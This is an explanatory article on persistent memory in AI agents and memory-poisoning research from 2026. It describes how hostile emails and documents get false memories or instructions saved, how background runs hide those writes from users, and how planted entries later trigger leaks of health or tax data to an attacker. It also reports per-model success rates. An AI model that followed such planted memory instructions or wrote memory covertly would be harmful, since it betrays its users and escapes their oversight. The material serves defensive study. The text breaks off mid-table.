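# Persistent memory in AI agents: long-lived manipulation and data leaks between customers

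## What does an AI agent remember, and where is it kept?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, files, databases and a web browser, to carry out tasks for a person. The model itself keeps nothing from one session (one conversation or one task run) to the next. When an agent seems to recall a customer's name or last month's project, software around the model has saved some text and put it back into the model's input. That saved text is the agent's persistent memory, and the text file, list or searchable database that holds it is the memory store.

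Persistent memory makes agents more useful but creates two new risks. A false or hostile note can get into the store and steer the agent for weeks. A note saved for one person can also be shown to another, sometimes without an attack.

Everything a model can use at a given moment is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and whatever the tools have returned. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this short-term memory and uses "long-term" for what outlasts the session. In the paper's account, long-term memory covers facts about the user or the environment, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and reusable procedures, which are sets of steps the agent loads when a similar task comes up. The paper rates procedures as the most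 consequential because they directly govern what the agent does, while facts only inform it.

### Which assistants have memory

ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, when users could first ask it to carry a detail into future chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), the company added a background process in April 2025 that reads past chats and builds a description of the user from them. It rebuilt that process in June 2026 and prepared to extend it to free accounts, after cutting the computing needed to serve them about fivefold. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at roughly 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to KOSMO's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. That figure includes people who have switched memory off.

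Anthropic's Claude has memory on by default for free and individual paid accounts and off by default for business ones. Since August 2026, its chat window and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, have shared a single memory, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google's Gemini and OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, also remember users. Memory is more limited where US health-privacy rules apply. OpenAI leaves its improved memory off by default in healthcare workspaces, and Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations with agreements under those rules.

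Persistent memory appears to be less common outside the big assistants. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, states that the vast majority of agents still keep nothing between sessions. The team gives no count and is introducing its own memory system, but the claim is still a good reason not to treat consumer chatbots as typical of all agents.

### Five ways to build a memory

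The simplest design saves the whole conversation history and gives it to the model each time. When the history outgrows the context window, the oldest part is left out. A user who can reopen old chats can see most of what the model sees, although chat windows often hide what the tools returned. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) used this design as the baseline when it compared four kinds of memory in a simulated email assistant. The design's weakness is that if a user states a preference and later reverses it, both statements stay in the transcript and the model has to work out which one holds. AAIF's *Agent memory* (2026), an overview from an industry body, describes this problem.

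Other assistants keep a short list of notes that a person can read. The agent changes the list with a tool, usually when the user asks, and the software inserts the entire list into the system prompt at every turn. Piet and colleagues, for example, instructed their agent to update the list when the user asked it to "remember", "store" or "save" something. ChatGPT's original saved memories were of this type, and OpenAI concedes that they missed whatever nobody had written down and became outdated over time. Claude's current memory is similar, but the user doesn't have to ask for something to be saved. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the model saves individual topics during the chat, and the user can open, edit or delete each one in the settings.

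OpenClaw writes text files. Its documentation, OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, describes a file named USER.md for preferences and another named MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions, both of which load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes hold the running detail. The two most recent load when the user starts afresh, and the agent can search the rest. Text gets into these files by several routes:

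- The user asks the agent to remember something.
- The agent records a fact on its own initiative as it works.
- Before the software condenses a long conversation to save space, it runs a hidden turn that prompts the agent to save anything important.
- A background process, on by default, promotes material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md.

The agent and its background jobs choose nearly everything that is stored, and the user can open every file. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, assume that users rarely do, because people talk to such agents through a messaging window, the files are kept elsewhere, and their volume grows daily. They did not survey anyone, but the assumption is reasonable. They also point out a loop in the design, in which the agent builds its input partly from these files, works on the task, and then edits the files that will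 shape its next input.

To make past conversations searchable, the software stores all of them, cut into pieces (of 512 characters in the *Trojan Hippo* experiments). It converts each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new message arrives, the software converts that too, finds the closest pieces (eight in the same experiments) and adds them to the model's input. Piet and colleagues note that users typically have no way to inspect such an index. When Claude searches old chats, though, the search appears as a step in the conversation, with links to the originals.

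The last common design uses a memory manager, a separate program that sits between the application and the model. In Mem0, a widely used example, a language model extracts short facts from each exchange and stores them in a searchable database. Before the next model call, the application searches that database and, as Mem0 describes the process, picks which of the returned facts go into the prompt. Mem0 used to make a second pass that compared new facts with old ones and then added, updated or deleted entries. In April 2026 the company replaced this with a single pass that only adds, because the second pass was slow and, as Mem0 acknowledges, overwriting sometimes erased key information. As a result, if a user moves from Austin to Seattle, the database keeps both cities until the application corrects the record. The application's developer decides which of the stored facts, if any, are shown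 to the person they describe.

Actual products mix these designs. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users get a summary page, but OpenAI says that it leaves things out and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. The same fact can be in several of these places, so a user who wants it gone has to remove the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected app that repeats it.

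### Write, retrieval, use

These designs look different but run through the same cycle, which *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reduces to two lines. M is the store, and U is the user's input, including any attached document. W is the writing step, R is the retrieval step, and G is the model generating its answer y. A prime marks the later version of any of these.

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

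y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the top line, the store after a session is the old store plus whatever the writing step added. In the bottom line, the answer in a later session depends on the new request and the entries retrieved for it.

A harmless example from Mem0's documentation shows how the cycle works. Suppose a traveller types "I prefer aisle seats" in March while booking a trip to Lisbon. The writing step turns this into an entry, "User prefers aisle seats", which M′ now contains. The session ends, and the model retains nothing from the conversation. In June she asks for a flight to London. The retrieval step compares that request with the store and returns the seat entry because it relates to flights, but not an unrelated note about her database software. The model receives the request and the entry together and books an aisle seat, even though she didn't mention seats in June.

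Any of the three stages can fail. The writing step may not save the remark, the search may not connect it with the new request, or the model may receive the entry and ignore it. The chance that the March remark affects the June booking is therefore the chance that it is written, times the chance that it is retrieved once written, times the chance that it is used once retrieved. With invented figures of 90, 80 and 50 percent, the result is 36 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a false entry, so an attack's success rate means little unless one knows which stages it counts. Pulipaka and colleagues measure each stage separately, partly for this reason.

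The ∪ sign fits a store that only grows, as Mem0's now does. Where software rewrites its notes, M′ replaces M. ChatGPT's background process, for instance, is meant to put "You're going to Singapore in July" into the past tense once the trip is over. This keeps memory current, but AAIF points out that with summarising, a mistaken conclusion can survive after the material behind it is no longer visible.

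### Why models trust what they retrieve

A language model receives its input as one continuous sequence. As a result, according to Dash and colleagues, nothing in the input's structure separates instructions from data, and when the input combines text from several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which passage came from where. Together these weaknesses make indirect prompt injection possible. An outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document, and the agent reads them during ordinary work and follows them as if its user had given them. The outsider needs no account on the system, and can target an email assistant knowing only the user's address.

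Developers have tried to counter this by training models to weigh text according to where it appears. Models learn to place a high degree of trust in the system prompt and to treat a fetched web page or an incoming email only as information. Filters that remove suspicious instructions also focus on what tools return. These defenses are not completely reliable, but they do give outside text less authority.

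Memory can bypass protections aimed at tool outputs. Once a sentence from an email is stored, the software typically inserts it into the system prompt at the start of later sessions, next to the developer's own instructions. The protections no longer apply because the sentence doesn't arrive as a tool output, and the model is more likely to follow it because it was trained to trust its system prompt. Piet and colleagues give this explanation, which best fits lists and files that load at the start of a session. Where a developer places search results or extracted facts elsewhere in the input, the added trust is presumably smaller, though Dash and colleagues find that agents generally treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge.

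The entry also tends to lose its origin. "User prefers aisle seats" reads the same whether the traveller typed it, the model guessed it from a single booking, or it came from a stranger's email. A memory's provenance is the record of where it came from, who caused it and when. In June 2026, Dash and colleagues saw no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems. Formatting rules can make the problem worse. OpenClaw's documentation calls for preferences to be written in USER.md as present-tense directives without dates, so the traveller's remark would become an instruction such as "Book aisle seats".

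OpenClaw now keeps provenance records alongside its memory files. It does not automatically load any file it has recorded as untrusted, and it bars untrusted material from the background process that writes to MEMORY.md. The principle behind such measures, as AAIF states it, is that a web page is a source and a note based on it may become a memory, but neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction just because it persists.

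### Two kinds of failure

A marketing email might lead the traveller's agent to save that she prefers a particular airline, making every later flight search favour that airline. This is a failure of integrity, in which a bad entry changes what the agent does. It can also happen without an attacker. If she booked one aisle seat because of a sore knee, the agent might record a permanent preference.

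Now suppose the entry is accurate and adds that she needs the aisle for a medical reason, and that a travel company's agent keeps notes on thousands of customers in one store. If her entry comes back in answer to another customer's request, that is a failure of confidentiality. The retrieval step looked for relevant text without checking whose it was. Johnson and colleagues make this check a condition of every read, so a user may retrieve only entries that are public or their own. Mem0 leaves the equivalent check to developers, advising them always to filter searches by user, agent or session so that memories do not mix.

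Manipulation and leaks between customers mostly need different defenses. A false note can mislead the agent even if each customer's store is perfectly separated, and checking every note for truth would not keep accurate ones from reaching other customers. An attack can also combine the two failures. In the one that Piet and colleagues study, a planted entry stays unused until the user mentions something sensitive, such as health or tax, and then causes the agent to send that information to the attacker.

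## How does a false memory get in?

An outsider who wants to mislead an agent for weeks must first make it save a false entry. Suppose a swindler wants the traveller's agent to hold a wrong email address for her travel agency. He has no password to her account and cannot open her memory files, but he can write to her. If the agent reads his message while sorting her inbox and saves the new address, he has nothing more to do. Researchers call this memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to save false or hostile content that affects its later sessions. The agent must still retrieve the false address later and use it for the attack to work.

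### An attacker who can only supply something to read

Pulipaka and colleagues give their attacker very little to work with. He cannot see the model's internals, the system prompt, the memory software or anything in the store. He never talks to the agent, and he is absent from the later session in which the entry matters. He controls only a web page, email, shared document or code repository that the user asks the agent to process. In the notation for the write stage, the user's input U consists of a request q and a document d, and the attacker changes only d:

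U* = (q, d ⊕ P(m))

Here m is the false memory, P(m) is the text the attacker writes around it so that the agent will save it, and ⊕ means adding this text to an otherwise harmless document. The write succeeds if W(U*, M), the set of entries that the writing step adds, contains m or an entry with the same meaning.

Other teams assume a similar attacker. Dash and colleagues also assume that he cannot impersonate the user. Zhang and colleagues give him one attempt, since he sends an email and never learns what the agent did with it, but they assume he can rehearse against a similar agent on his own machine. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, distinguish strangers, who know only what is public, from colleagues, contractors and clients, who know names and current projects and can therefore write a more convincing message.

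Older experiments assumed a stronger attacker. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) points out that AgentPoison, an attack that Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumed the attacker could write directly to the agent's database. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct poisoning, as opposed to indirect poisoning, which leaves hostile content where an agent may come across it. Torres and colleagues consider the older assumption impractical because an outsider would need the user's credentials. That objection is fair for a personal assistant but less fair for an agent that many people share, where one user can plant entries just by talking to it. Experiments with direct access show how much harm an entry can do once it is in the store, but not whether an outsider could put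 it there.

Memory systems rarely store a document word for word. They select, shorten and reword it, and Wang and colleagues argue that this processing defeats older attacks that assumed verbatim storage. Zang and colleagues ran four published indirect attacks against four open-source memory systems, and on average the hostile content survived being written to memory in 59.4 percent of cases. When they adjusted the planted text to resemble requests a user might make later, which ought to help retrieval, survival fell to 47.3 percent. The attacker has only one piece of text, and changes meant to help retrieval can make it less likely to be stored. Both teams went on to build attacks that lose less at the writing step, so a determined attacker can reduce the protection that summarising gives.

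### How an agent comes to write something down

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, meaning four kinds of event that put text into long-term memory:

- The agent meets an explicit instruction to remember something and carries it out.
- The system prompt contains a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges that some incoming content qualifies.
- The software condenses a long conversation into notes when the context window fills up or the session ends.
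- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

An attacker who uses the explicit instruction dictates the memory entry. In the other channels, the model decides what to save, so the attacker only needs to make his content look worth keeping.

The team lists nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two, mentioned earlier, are in the model, which can confuse instructions with data and lose track of sources. Two are in the prompts. The rules about what to save vaguely ask for "relevant" or "important" information, and the prompts for condensing a conversation do not ask the model to treat untrusted material differently. The other five are in the system's design. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save. Text from every source shares one context window. An outsider can make condensing happen sooner by supplying long content that fills the window.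 Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent adopts it. An agent that revises its own procedures also treats each step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a planted step can become more firmly established every time it runs.

The team derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases across work such as email, calendars, web browsing and running code. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes is an open-source agent from Nous Research that also writes its own procedures. After each task, a second model checked the store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it found one.

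| Attack class | What the planted content does | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something | 18.25 | 42.67 |
| Conditional command | Makes the save depend on an ordinary reply from the user | 67.89 | 76.00 |
| Repetition | Repeats a claim so that condensing treats it as important | 45.10 | 85.17 |
| Plausible fact | States something false without any instruction | 8.33 | 64.50 |
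| False precedent | Describes a successful past task that never took place | 31.67 | 73.33 |
| Planted procedure | Adds an unwanted step to a reusable procedure | not applicable | 58.33 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 66.67 |

Hermes saved hostile content about twice as often as OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues say this is because Hermes has a more permissive rule for saving and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. The gap is widest for plausible facts, which contain no command that a cautious model could detect. Hermes also adds its stored memory to the system prompt at the start of every session, while the tested version of OpenClaw looked up memories only when the agent chose to search. Saved entries affected a follow-up session in 64.70 percent of cases on Hermes and 17.40 percent on OpenClaw. The team concludes that agents become easier to exploit as they save and retrieve memories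 more readily, although this also helps them with long tasks.

Two agents are weak evidence for that rule, because they differ in more than eagerness and nobody varied eagerness alone. The delivery was also partly artificial, because in the email, Slack and web cases the agents received the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of fetching it with a tool. The label may have made both agents more careful than they would be in ordinary use.

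An experiment by Torres and colleagues also supports this conclusion. They simulated an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations, and tested it with five different memory designs. Across 16 attack scenarios, the agents saved about 98 percent of the hostile content, because most of the designs store every event they process. The planted messages mostly stated false facts or made polite requests, roughly the kind of content that OpenClaw saved least often in MPBench. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which records lessons from past attempts, saved less than 100 percent. Both transform content before saving it, and some of the hostile part was lost in the process. The models were small, including GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but their caution made little difference because most of the designs didn't let them decide what to save.

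### What six leading models saved

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do leave the decision to the model, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested how easily a document can sway it. They assembled 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory the attacker wants saved. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings, code, patents and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned behaviour, such as a preference or belief to attribute to the user, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as how the agent should use its tools.

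The researchers used a single reusable attack text and inserted each false memory into it. They had developed the text on separate documents and against other models, so it can succeed without being tailored to a particular victim. They counted a false memory as saved only when another model judged that the entry matched the intended meaning, so a mere note about the document did not count.

The researchers tested the attack on each model under two arrangements. In the model-managed one, the model had a memory tool and decided when to use it. In the manager-run one, the researchers removed the tool, and a memory manager modelled on Mem0 saved the memories. The figures are percentages of attempts that produced the intended entry.

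| Model | Behaviour, model-managed | Behaviour, manager-run | Action, model-managed | Action, manager-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model throughout, yet when it managed its own memory it still saved nearly two thirds of the false preferences and beliefs. It saved false actions at a tenth of that rate. When an attack failed, Claude more often refused openly, while the other models tended to silently ignore the planted text and continue the user's task. Users who see an open refusal also learn that something in the document was wrong.

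The manager-run arrangement produced fewer false entries for every model. In this experiment the manager read only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the false claim could reach the store only if the assistant repeated or acknowledged it. Other systems may give the manager the full text of every email and web page, which would remove this protection.

These rates are for a strong attack, and a typical one does worse. An earlier method, run for comparison, succeeded in under 5 percent of attempts on both GPT models with model-managed memory, though in over 60 percent on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek for behavioural goals. Phrasing also matters a great deal. In a smaller test of 20 versions of the planted text, the write rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from zero to 100 percent. The language of the document made little difference. When the planted text was in English but the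 200 documents containing it were in 20 other languages, GPT-5.5 saved 99.5 percent of the false memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 66 percent.

### The software around the model

To check whether the table can be read as a ranking of models, Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the software around three of them: the system prompt, the assistant's stated identity, the memory tool, the place where memories appear and the way an uploaded document reaches the model. They ran 100 of the pairs, half behavioural and half about actions, through each combination. The columns name the style of software, and the figures are again write rates in percent.

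| Model | ChatGPT-style | Claude-style | Gemini-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 went from saving nearly everything to saving almost nothing, with no change to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved twice as many false memories in ChatGPT-style software as in its own. But some of Claude's resistance came from the model, because even in the ChatGPT-style software it saved 56 percent of the action memories, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.5 and all of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

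The researchers changed every part of the software at once, so the test does not show which part mattered. The Claude-style system prompt warns explicitly about malicious memories and the ChatGPT-style one does not. That warning may have helped, but GPT-5.5 did even better in the Gemini-style software, where the researchers list no such warning. The way each product marks the boundaries of a document may matter as much. The ChatGPT-style version passed documents to the model as plain text, while the Gemini-style version enclosed them in a structured record with a file name and type. The researchers used the attack from the main experiment on every combination, so an attacker who adapted the text to the Claude-style software might succeed against GPT-5.5 more than 3 percent of the time.

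If a company chooses a model for its security record but runs it in its own software instead of the maker's product, only part of that record still applies.

### Checks on live products

A laboratory copy can differ from the product, especially because the researchers had to reconstruct some system prompts from leaks and observation, so they tried 25 attacks by hand on each of four public websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. In some runs Gemini replied that it could not form memories although the user had switched the feature on, and in others it reported saving a memory that never appeared among the user's memories.

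On the website, the researchers tried only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The result of 24 out of 25 therefore shows that their copies were faithful, not how likely a random attack is to work on Claude. A rough estimate of that chance multiplies the success rates of the two steps. In the laboratory, 64.2 percent of the behavioural attacks worked on Sonnet 4.6, and 18 of the 19 tried on the website worked again, which gives about 61 percent. For actions, the estimate is 6.5 percent, since all six worked again. Both estimates assume that an attack that failed in the laboratory would also fail on the website.

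The counts also describe products as they stood in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic changed their memory systems.

### One email, read while the user is away

In the experiments so far, an attack counted as a success even if the assistant announced the save. A user who reads "I've updated your memory" after asking for a document summary can open the settings and delete the entry. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a harder test, in which an attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, nothing the user sees reveals the save, and the memory then changes the agent's behaviour in a separate session.

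The researchers built a benchmark called WhisperBench around a working mail server. Each case places one hostile email among ordinary ones in an inbox and pairs it with a later request that would bring out the false memory. The cases cover health and safety, financial loss, misinformation, cybersecurity and disrupted work. The researchers drafted 200 cases and kept 108. Their attack method, MemGhost, is a small language model trained to write hostile emails using a simplified agent they built for practice. They used 52 cases for training and held back 56 to measure the result.

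On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, a single email achieved all three aims in 87.5 percent of the held-out cases, or 49 of 56. It achieved them in 71.4 percent, or 40 of 56, against Sonnet 4.6 on an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for making agents. Five simple hand-written attacks never achieved all three against either model, so the danger here comes from an attacker who prepares. The prepared attack also worked on systems it had not targeted. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 82.1 percent of cases on Hermes and 85.7 percent on a version of OpenClaw whose files the researchers had replaced with Mem0's database.

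These headline figures come from background runs, in which a scheduler starts the agent and no user is waiting. When the user asked the agent to check the inbox, success dropped to 75.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's rate fell mainly because the attack was visible more often. The model saved the false memory almost equally often in both modes, in 96.4 percent of background runs and 94.6 percent of requested runs. But the attack stayed hidden in every background run and in only 82.1 percent of requested runs.

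Background work can hide a change to memory because designers do not want an assistant to message the user every time it finds nothing to report. OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals and gives it a prompt in place of a user's message. The agent reads new mail with the same tools and memory that it uses in conversation. If nothing needs the user's attention, it ends its reply with a fixed code. The software removes the code and, by default, discards the rest of the reply if it is no longer than 300 characters. Hermes has a similar marker that suppresses delivery. The agent can therefore edit its memory files during the run, finish with the code and send the user nothing.

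The user has no other easy way to see that the agent has written to its memory. OpenClaw's developers treat it as a bug when the agent's tool calls or intermediate reasoning appear in the chat window. Users can turn on a display of tool activity, but an agent that runs all day produces more than most people would read. In a conversation, the agent tends to describe what it is doing, and the user can ask. Zhang and colleagues found that when the user asked the agent to report every action, most of the attacks no longer stayed hidden, but many of the false memories were still saved.

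MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2 percent of requested runs, but the attack went unnoticed in only 21.4 percent. The model kept printing its reasoning in the chat, which accidentally exposed the attack. Models that work quietly and reply briefly, as customers generally prefer, make such attacks harder to notice.

The 87.5 percent success rate needs some discounting. The researchers kept a case only if the false memory worked when they inserted it directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the same pairing that produced the highest figure among the frontier models. This makes sense for testing whether an email can plant a memory, because they could learn little about the email from a memory that never changes anything. But if none of the 92 rejected ideas could have worked, the success rate over all 200 would be about 47 percent. The test also starts with the email already in the inbox,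 so it doesn't account for spam filters. The team left out Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, because of the cost.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark from Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is more recent. The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and added GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash to see whether the results hold for other models. *MemForm* (2026), an October benchmark, also tests poisoning at the moment memories form.

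MemoryDojo tests an agent on 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker acts only once, by appending hostile text to one tool result. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, each in a new session, and keeps updating its memory. In 31 of the sequences, the researchers first load a harmless history averaging 48 sessions to see whether a fuller memory would crowd out the malicious content.

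They repeated this with five open-source memory systems: A-MEM (linked notes), Graphiti (a graph of people and things), Letta (a layered store), Mem0 (extracted facts) and Memora (facts combined with records of events). All five were susceptible to poisoning, to very different degrees, and refining the text for a particular memory system raised success by roughly 2 to 31 percent. The team measures success by what the agent does in later sessions, not by whether the text was stored. To check storage, a model inspects the memory after the poisoned session and counts the complete text, a reworded version or a fragment of its meaning. Pulipaka and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required the entry to match the attacker's intended meaning.

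The two experiments also differ in what reaches the memory system. After each session, MemoryDojo passes it a record of the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and everything the tools returned. The memory system therefore receives the hostile text even if the agent ignored it and never mentioned it to the user. In Pulipaka and colleagues' manager-run arrangement, the planted claim stayed out of the store if the assistant didn't mention it. That protection is missing in MemoryDojo, where the outcome depends on what the memory system selects from the record. Developers who connect a memory manager to an agent choose between these arrangements when they decide which parts of a session to pass on.

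Yang and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini, so their results do not show whether Anthropic's later models have kept Sonnet 4.6's resistance to false memories about actions.

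## When does a planted memory act, and how long does it last?

Suppose the swindler's email has worked and the traveller's agent now holds a false address for her travel agency. The entry has no effect until the model receives it. If the agent keeps its notes in a list or file that loads every time, the model receives the false address in every session, even when she is asking about her garden. If the software instead searches the stored entries, the model receives the address only when her request resembles that entry.

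### Which requests bring the entry back

Software that searches by meaning scores each stored entry m against the new request q:

score(q, m) = cos(e(q), e(m))

Here e turns a text into its embedding, a list of numbers, and the cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software passes the k highest-scoring entries to the model, and the developer chooses k. A note about the agency's address scores well against "Ask the agency to move my Lisbon flight" but not against a question about pruning roses. The false entry therefore stays out of most sessions without any effort by the attacker. But the search usually returns k entries even when they match poorly, so in a small store it can return an irrelevant one.

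Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much the subject of a request affects whether a false memory comes back. They took 200 false memories about behaviour and 200 about actions, put each into a store with harmless memories, and opened a new session without the hostile document. Half of the new requests were on the same subject as the false memory. The researchers tested a similarity search over 40 to 60 entries, which returned the closest 15 (k = 15) and then the closest 5 (k = 5), and a memory manager, a language model that read every stored entry and picked the useful ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the false memory came back, as a range across the six models tested.

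| How the software picks entries | Behaviour, related request | Behaviour, unrelated request | Action, related request | Action, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manager | 90–95 | 3–8 | 94–98 | 13–18 |
| Search, 15 closest | 97–99 | 34–44 | 100 | 99 |
| Search, 5 closest | 90–92 | 3–6 | 100 | 98–99 |

The 34 to 44 percent rate for unrelated requests arises mostly because the search returns 15 entries whether or not they are relevant. An entry picked at random from a store of 40 to 60 would be among those 15 in 25 to 38 percent of searches. Returning only five entries nearly removes the problem for false preferences and beliefs, but it does nothing for false memories about actions. Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories about actions still appear because a request to an agent resembles almost any note about how the agent should work. For example, an instruction about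 handling exported files looks relevant to most tasks that involve a file. The test stores were also small, and a store full of genuine working notes would contain more entries that could rank above the false one.

### What the model does with the entry

A model that receives a false memory may still ignore it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested behavioural memories in conversations of three to six turns, and a second model judged whether the false memory had influenced the answers. When the request was related to the memory, it influenced the answers in 42 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and up to 85 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the request was unrelated, it did so in 0 to 6 percent. The researchers tested action memories by giving agents tasks in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. The agents carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89 percent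 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of related tasks and in 6 to 17 percent of unrelated ones.

The behavioural figures count any detectable influence, however slight. The influence changed the substance of 63 to 84 percent of the affected answers, depending on the model.

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute these results to models mistaking the false memory for useful background about the user. A model often treats an invented health condition, religious practice or money problem as a requirement and plans around it. If the false memory is a brand preference, the model may recommend that brand unprompted. Both kinds of answer look like good personal service, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

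GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved instructions to send private data somewhere less often than any other kind of action memory, but once such an instruction was stored, both acted on it more often than on any other kind. Agents' behavior also varied with the kind of work, as they followed the false memory in 27 of 30 server administration tasks but in only 5 of 54 tasks for a social media manager.

Most models do not mention a false memory when they do not act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of the 134 agent tasks in which it did not follow the memory, while the other five models did so 1 to 12 times each. Ignoring the entry avoids harm in that session but leaves it in the store for the next related request.

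In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker by trial and error until it could reliably plant false entries that ranked high in searches. The agent could also look up the true value with a tool, and it often read the false entry and still gave the right answer. This is encouraging for facts that have an authoritative source, such as the false address, which the traveller's agent could compare with the agency's earlier emails. But the agent has nowhere to look up whether she prefers a particular airline, so invented preferences may be harder to catch this way.

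### Multiplying the stages

The chance that one hostile document changes a later answer is the chance that the agent saves the document's content to memory, times the chance that it later retrieves that memory, times the chance that it then uses the memory in its answer.

For behavioural memories, with the model managing its own memory and the user later making a related request, the rates for two of the models are:

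Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40

GPT-5.4: 0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42 ≈ 0.39

GPT-5.4 saves nearly every false memory and Claude saves fewer than two thirds of them, but the two are equally risky because retrieved memories are much less likely to affect GPT-5.4's answers. Comparing only the write rates would make GPT-5.4 look about one and a half times as risky.

Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the memories a model agrees to save are no more persuasive to it than the rest. Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same cases through all three stages for five models, using 100 related requests for each. The measured results, in percent, are all higher than the products.

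| Model | Product of separate rates | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 58.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 | 73.9 |

Claude has the largest gap in use rate. It saved 72 of 100 false memories, the memory manager retrieved 63 of those, and 52 affected the answer. That is a use rate of 82.5 percent of retrieved memories, compared with 69 percent when the researchers placed every false memory in the store themselves. The false memories that Claude accepted when saving also tended to influence its later answers. GPT-5.4 saved 94, the manager retrieved 90, and 41 affected the answer. GPT-5.4 therefore saved more false memories than Claude, but fewer affected its answers, although with 100 cases each, chance could explain part of the 11-point difference.

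Results for actions are quite different. Claude saved only three of 100 false action memories, but all three were later retrieved and worked. The other four models ended between 60 and 66 percent. Claude's advantage comes entirely from refusing to save most of the entries.

These figures apply when a user gives the agent a hostile document and later raises the same subject. When the later request was unrelated, the end-to-end rate with the memory manager was at most 1 percent for behaviour and 5 percent for actions. Planted memories later took effect about 60 percent of the time in the simulated office assistant that Torres and colleagues tested, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*.

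### Entries that act on a sensitive subject

An attacker can also specify in the memory entry when the agent should act on it. In the Trojan Hippo attack by Piet and colleagues, one hostile email plants an instruction that applies only when the user brings up finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. In a searchable store, an entry that mentions tax also scores well against a message about tax, so the search tends to retrieve the instruction when its condition is met.

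After the agent had read the email, the simulated user went through up to 100 ordinary sessions. The user then raised the sensitive subject, and the attack succeeded if the agent emailed the user's details to the attacker. The table shows the success rate after 100 ordinary sessions, without any of the defenses the team also tested. For GPT-5, the researchers reused emails they had refined against GPT-5-mini.

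| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused emails |
|---|---|---|---|
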